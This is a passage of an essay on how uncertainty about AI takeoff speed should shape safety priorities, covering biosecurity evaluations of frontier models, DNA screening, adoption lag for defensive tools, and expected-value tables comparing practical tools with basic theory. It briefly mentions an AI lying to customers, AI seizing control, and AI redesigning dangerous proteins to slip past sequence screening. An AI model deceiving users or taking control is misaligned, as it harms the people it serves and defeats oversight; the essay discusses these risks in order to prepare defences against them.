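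Designing a new weapon still seems harder for AI. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists such a project would need, partly because it had few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that two pandemic experts reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic's newest model has not crossed this threshold, but doubts that the company's tests would reveal a sudden jump before it happened.

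The 2025 trial is an outdated measure of the advice AI can give, but it is still the best evidence on how beginners use such advice in a laboratory. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* would expect outbreaks caused by people to become twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

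AI helps with biological defence as well. Anthropic gave five teams Mythos 5.1 and 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best general team beat one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model.

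Companies that make DNA can also improve their screening. An AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its genetic sequence no longer looks like anything on a list of threats. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs whose makers had recently updated them to catch such redesigns. Two reliably detected redesigned sequences in fragments as short as 50 DNA letters, and the others improved after a further upgrade. Horvitz still thinks companies urgently need methods that rely less on comparing sequences. Even a perfect program can't catch orders placed with companies that don't use it.

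### A tool that takes three months to adopt

Suppose a DNA company needs three months to adopt a new screening tool, because it has to test the tool, connect it to its ordering system and train its staff. The table compares a company that starts adopting the tool on the first day of takeoff with one that already uses it.

| Length of takeoff | Months of help if adoption starts on day one | Months of help if already in use | Share of takeoff gained by early adoption |
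|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21 | 24 | 13% |
| 12 months | 9 | 12 | 25% |
| 6 months | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 months | 0 | 3 | 100% |

Early adoption adds three months of use in every row. A company that starts late still has the tool for most of a 24-month takeoff, but never has it during a three-month one. If the first few months of protection are worth more than later ones, early adoption is more valuable in a shorter takeoff.

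This stops being true for very short takeoffs. In a two-week takeoff, early adoption gains at most two weeks, and people may be unable to use even that time. If officials need three weeks to discuss a forecast and act on it, a forecasting tool won't help them, however long they have had it. A program that automatically blocks suspicious DNA orders could still be useful.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with a scenario in which people live through a century of technological change but are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Decision-makers would then find time-saving tools especially valuable, but they would have very little time to learn to use them, which is another reason to start early.

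Three months is probably too optimistic for some tools. If rival governments need 18 months to agree on a verification system, they would still be negotiating when a 12-month takeoff ended, even if they started on its first day. A company might be able to install a new forecasting tool in a week, so it would lose little by waiting.

### Whether to build the tools now

Tools built today might be obsolete within weeks of the start of takeoff. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that some will be, and advise against work that AI will soon do easily. But they think a short-lived improvement can be worthwhile if it comes at a critical time, or if it produces data that helps developers build the next version. Much of the work of adopting a tool also carries over when the model changes. A DNA company that already screens orders with AI has contracts, tests and trained staff in place, and may need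 only a day to switch to a better model. It would save less time if the next AI worked so differently that staff had to start again.

Another objection is that better models might help attackers and defenders equally, since a model that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a criminal. But developers can still decide who gets a skill first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a system through which organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted model. The objection is stronger when attackers can get the skill elsewhere. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute explains that coding agents may learn to recreate restricted biology tools from what the tools' makers have published.

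Restricted access gives defenders time, which helps only if they use it. In computer security, they can repair flaws. In biology, much of the useful work is physical, such as building vaccine factories and storing protective equipment, and a head start of a few months may be too short for it. People can also choose, to some extent, which tools to speed up. A better DNA-screening system gives attackers little help. A model that is better at finding software flaws helps them a great deal, and it may also be better at AI research, which would bring takeoff closer.

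A third objection is that later AI could build better tools than we can. Suppose a tool twice as good as today's will be available on the first day of takeoff, and adopting it from scratch takes three months. Count one month of using today's tool as one unit of help. In a six-month takeoff, today's tool gives 6 units if people already use it. Waiting for the better tool also gives 6, because people use it for only three months, at 2 units a month. Waiting gives more help in a 12-month takeoff (18 units instead of 12) and less in a four-month one (2 instead of 4).

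However, people who adopt today's tool can still switch to the better one. If having today's tool lets them switch immediately, they get 12 units in the six-month takeoff, twice as much as from either choice alone. Later AI also can't prevent a disaster that happens before it exists.

Later AI also can't give a new tool a track record. A forecasting system that appears in the first week of a three-month takeoff may be excellent, but a president deciding whether to shut down a data centre will have little evidence of that. If people had been using an earlier version for two years, they could check hundreds of its forecasts against what happened. That record would be weaker evidence about a new model inside the same system, but officials would at least know how to test it and which kinds of question the earlier version had handled badly.

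## How uncertainty about takeoff speed should set priorities

An AI safety researcher with a free month could spend it on a practical tool, such as a program that screens DNA orders, or on basic theory, such as how to tell whether an AI shares its makers' goals. The tool will probably do more good if takeoff is gradual, because people will have time to adopt it. The theory may do more good if takeoff is sudden, because there will be little time for anyone else to work it out. Researchers, funders and governments all have to choose without knowing which kind of takeoff to expect.

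### What industry will do anyway

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that people who disagree about takeoff speed also disagree about what their job is. In a sudden takeoff, he argued, the danger of an AI seizing control never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022. Few new people would have a reason to work on it, so those already worried would do most of the safety research. He argued that they should pick a technical problem and try to solve it, like scientists in any other field.

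In a gradual takeoff, companies meet many of the same problems early, in systems too weak to seize control. A company whose AI lies to customers has to fix the problem to keep selling the product. Industry would then put far more people on such problems than the early researchers could. Shlegeris thought the early researchers should therefore look for the parts that industry will neglect through lack of caution or foresight. He called this a "weird collaboration across time" with the people who will later be in charge of powerful systems. Choosing a project then partly means predicting "what things will be obvious to whom when".

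This changed how Shlegeris saw some well-known safety proposals. In one, developers use today's AI to help people judge the next AI's answers. In another, called debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. He came to think that companies would try simple versions of both without prompting, since people who already use AI to answer questions will obviously use it to check answers too. He now saw Christiano and Geoffrey Irving's work on these proposals mainly as a study of how far such methods can go.

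Irving has since begun pursuing a range of neglected research ideas himself through his new nonprofit, Resolution, which he discussed in an interview with Reed (2026). He thinks the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. A small group adds little by joining a plan that several large companies already share, but its work on neglected ideas could be very valuable if that plan fails.

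Shlegeris's account links the speed of takeoff to whether industry has noticed the danger. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objects to this kind of link because people who say "slow takeoff" often assume other things without saying so, such as that the world has noticed the danger. By late 2026 OpenAI had twice paused training over safety, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had let outside evaluators in. A six-week takeoff that began now would be sudden, but industry would already have done a good deal of safety research. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff therefore still has to ask what industry is neglecting, which depends on which problems narrow progress has already exposed.

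Companies may also notice a problem and still neglect it. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published in February 2026, Cotra said companies planned to use AI for safety research but had not committed to any particular amount. She feared that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety.

### The case for preparing for the less likely takeoff

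In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety researchers should generally concentrate on fast takeoffs, meaning those that last months or less. They reasoned that a gradual takeoff would alarm the public and might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before, so one more researcher would make little difference in that case.

Suppose each doubling of the total work on safety helps by the same amount. One more person-year is then worth an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the total. If people do 1,000 person-years of work in a sudden takeoff and 100,000 in a gradual one, an extra person-year is worth 100 times as much in the sudden case. Someone who gives a sudden takeoff only a 10 per cent chance should still prepare for it, because the expected benefit is about 11 times as large:

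(0.1 × 100) ÷ (0.9 × 1) ≈ 11.

They should switch only if the chance of a sudden takeoff falls below about 1 per cent.

This calculation assumes that a little more work always helps a little. But if the problem takes 10,000 person-years to solve and a sudden takeoff allows only 1,000, one more person-year achieves nothing. A commenter raised a similar worry, and the reply was that this should change the argument only modestly, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

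Suppose solving the problem takes anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years of work, with each tenfold range equally likely. If people would otherwise do 1,000 person-years before a sudden takeoff, an extra 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of completing the solution. If they would otherwise do 100,000 before a gradual one, the chance is about 0.01 per cent. The extra work is therefore nearly a hundred times as likely to complete the solution in the sudden case. But someone with good evidence that the problem needs at least 5,000 person-years should expect the extra 100 to achieve nothing in a sudden takeoff, because the total would reach only 1,100.

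In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, with later updates), Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, called the argument reasonable but thought takeoffs of months or less might be too improbable to deserve the highest priority. He suggested that the best focus might be takeoffs of a few years. He also expected "Sputnik moments" before AI reached human level, which would draw more people into both AI safety and AI development. A faster takeoff therefore might not leave safety any more neglected relative to the rest of AI.

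Tomasik thought it was probably more useful to ask who would control the outcome, a few developers of a seed AI or society at large, than how long takeoff would last. If a few developers would control it, altruists should try to influence a small group of experts, or the executives and generals above them. If society would, then laws, public attitudes and people without technical training matter too, because they affect how people use AI and how much research gets done.

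Takeoff speed does not necessarily determine whether the public would know about a takeoff or whether the government could intervene. A six-week takeoff could happen at a company whose models the government can order off the market, as it did in June 2026, while a five-year takeoff could happen inside a secret military project.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited their advice to technical research. They thought it was a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a broader strategy, because the strategy may affect the speed. Their example was AI modelled on the brain. Someone who assumes a sudden takeoff would oppose building it, because people would find it hard to understand and control. But an AI that is hard to understand might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a sudden takeoff less likely. If gradual takeoffs are much safer, building brain-like AI could be the better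 choice. For the same reason, a government that prepares only for a sudden takeoff may overlook laws that would slow the takeoff down.

### Work that takes years at any speed

Some research takes a long time however many people do it. If safety research needs six years and takeoff lasts five, even a gradual takeoff will end too soon unless the work started beforehand. Cotra gave the example of a deep theoretical problem that takes several insights to solve. A hundred AIs can look for the first insight at once, but they can't make much progress on the second until one of them has found the first.

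*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this kind of limit in a model of takeoff. If a project gives safety research m times its usual share of computing power, safety knowledge grows at

0.5 + 0.5√m

times its usual rate. Moving all computing power to safety multiplies the share by 20 but the rate by only 2.7. Work that would have taken two years still takes nearly nine months, which is too long for a six-week takeoff. The formula is an assumption rather than a measurement, and better automated researchers might beat it.

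A solution also has to spread to everyone who can build a dangerous AI, and how long that takes depends on how easily others can check it. Mathematicians often accept a new proof within months. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists didn't accept this until the 1960s. Cotra thinks proposals such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down need years to become familiar enough for politicians to consider them.

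People who start early risk working on the wrong problem, which Ord called "nearsightedness" in another 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He preferred early work that would stay useful whatever happened, such as training people, raising money and finding out which risks mattered most. He accepted that research with many successive stages should start sooner but was unsure how much sooner, and examples from business suggested a couple of years at most.

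When Ord wrote that, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, so only a couple of years may remain, and theoretical work that needs that kind of lead time has to start now.

Bostrom thought that most preparations for a slow takeoff would become obsolete as better solutions appeared. Tomasik replied that early ideas can last. For example, *The Terminator* still influences how journalists write about AI, and mathematical results about what algorithms can do remain valid.

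### One month, two kinds of takeoff

The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates. They give the good that one extra month of work does, in arbitrary units.

| One month spent on | Sudden takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tools | 0.1 | 1 |
| Basic theory | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Let p be the chance of a sudden takeoff. The expected values are

tools: 0.1p + 1(1 − p)

theory: 1.5p + 0.3(1 − p).

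When the probability of a sudden takeoff, p, is 25 per cent, tools have an expected value of 0.775 and theory has 0.6. The two are equal when p is one third, and theory is better above that. The threshold depends on how much better tools are in a gradual takeoff (0.7) and how much better theory is in a sudden one (1.4). The researcher should therefore switch to theory when the odds of a sudden takeoff reach 0.7 to 1.4, or 1 to 2.

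The next table shows where the threshold moves if we halve or double one value and leave the others alone.

| Value changed | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in a gradual takeoff (1) | 13% | 55% |
| Theory in a sudden takeoff (1.5) | 52% | 19% |
| Theory in a gradual takeoff (0.3) | 38% | 22% |
| Tools in a sudden takeoff (0.1) | 33% | 35% |

The threshold is most sensitive to the value of tools in a gradual takeoff. At a 25 per cent chance of a sudden takeoff, theory becomes the better choice once that value drops below about 0.77. It could easily drop that far if a company would have built the same tool a few months later, so Shlegeris's question about industry is very important.

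The four values aren't equally uncertain, although halving and doubling them treats them as if they were. The 0.1 for tools in a sudden takeoff could be ten times too low for an automatic tool that people are already using when takeoff begins, and correcting it would raise the threshold to 58 per cent. The 1.5 for theory could be far too high. If theory can't be finished in time and is worth only 0.1 in a sudden takeoff, tools are the better priority unless a sudden takeoff is certain.

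The table also assumes that success is worth the same in both cases. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions a similar assumption about dates. Its two sets of guesses value a future without an AI takeover roughly 30 to 50 per cent more if AI automates AI research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. One reason is that a small group is more likely to seize power if automation comes earlier. If success were similarly worth 40 per cent more in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one, the threshold in the example would rise from 33 to 41 per cent. Forethought warns that its guesses might have come out in a different order on another day.

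A third option, work that helps in both scenarios, may be better than the other two. Sarma and colleagues observe that plans for harder scenarios often work in easier ones. For example, a system that can halt a training run within a minute is useful whether takeoff lasts days or years. If a month of work on such a system were worth 0.8 in either case, it would be the best choice whenever the chance of a sudden takeoff was between about 22 and 42 per cent.

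The calculation so far concerns one extra month. If a hundred people followed it, they would all build tools and soon run out of good ones to build. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) recommends treating everyone's work as a portfolio. Ord is writing about when transformative AI will arrive, and he thinks governments and academics should give early dates more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it. They could then miss slower projects, such as founding a research field, that would be enormously valuable if there is time.

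### What to watch if you expect a sudden takeoff

Suppose a researcher gives a sudden takeoff an 80 per cent chance. Theory is worth 1.26 a month to them, or about 15.1 over a year. If they could learn for certain which takeoff was coming, they would always choose the right work and expect 1.4 a month, or 16.8 over a year. They could therefore spend up to 1.2 months of the year finding out and still break even. A researcher who gives a sudden takeoff a 25 per cent chance could spend up to 3.7 months. Real evidence never provides certainty, so the sensible limits are lower.

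Most news about narrow AI would not change what the first researcher does. To lower their probability of a sudden takeoff from 80 per cent to one third, evidence would have to favour a gradual takeoff by 8 to 1. Christiano's revenue test gives at most 2.6 to 1 at $50 billion a year, which would leave them at about 61 per cent and still working on theory. Ord advises people who take later dates seriously to spend less time on daily AI news, and the same advice suits this researcher.

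Some narrow progress should still change plans. Better coding models may shorten the time until takeoff, and a theory project that needs two years is a poor choice if takeoff is only one year away. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which developments should trigger a change of plan. One such trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, which should lead people to revise any plan that relies on AGI being distant. Anthropic's figure for work done with only high-level supervision is worth following for this reason, although it measures something slightly different.

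Cotra suggested that if AI became very good at mathematical research, as it since has, funders should consider moving money towards mathematical safety work, where AI could do much more of the work. Someone who expects a six-week takeoff has a particular reason to make this shift now, while there is still time to check what the AI produces.

Defensive tools deserve attention from someone unsure about takeoff speed if the tools can work without a long human decision and will be in use before takeoff starts. A better Go program meets neither condition, but a better protein predictor might meet both if a vaccine maker already uses it in its work.
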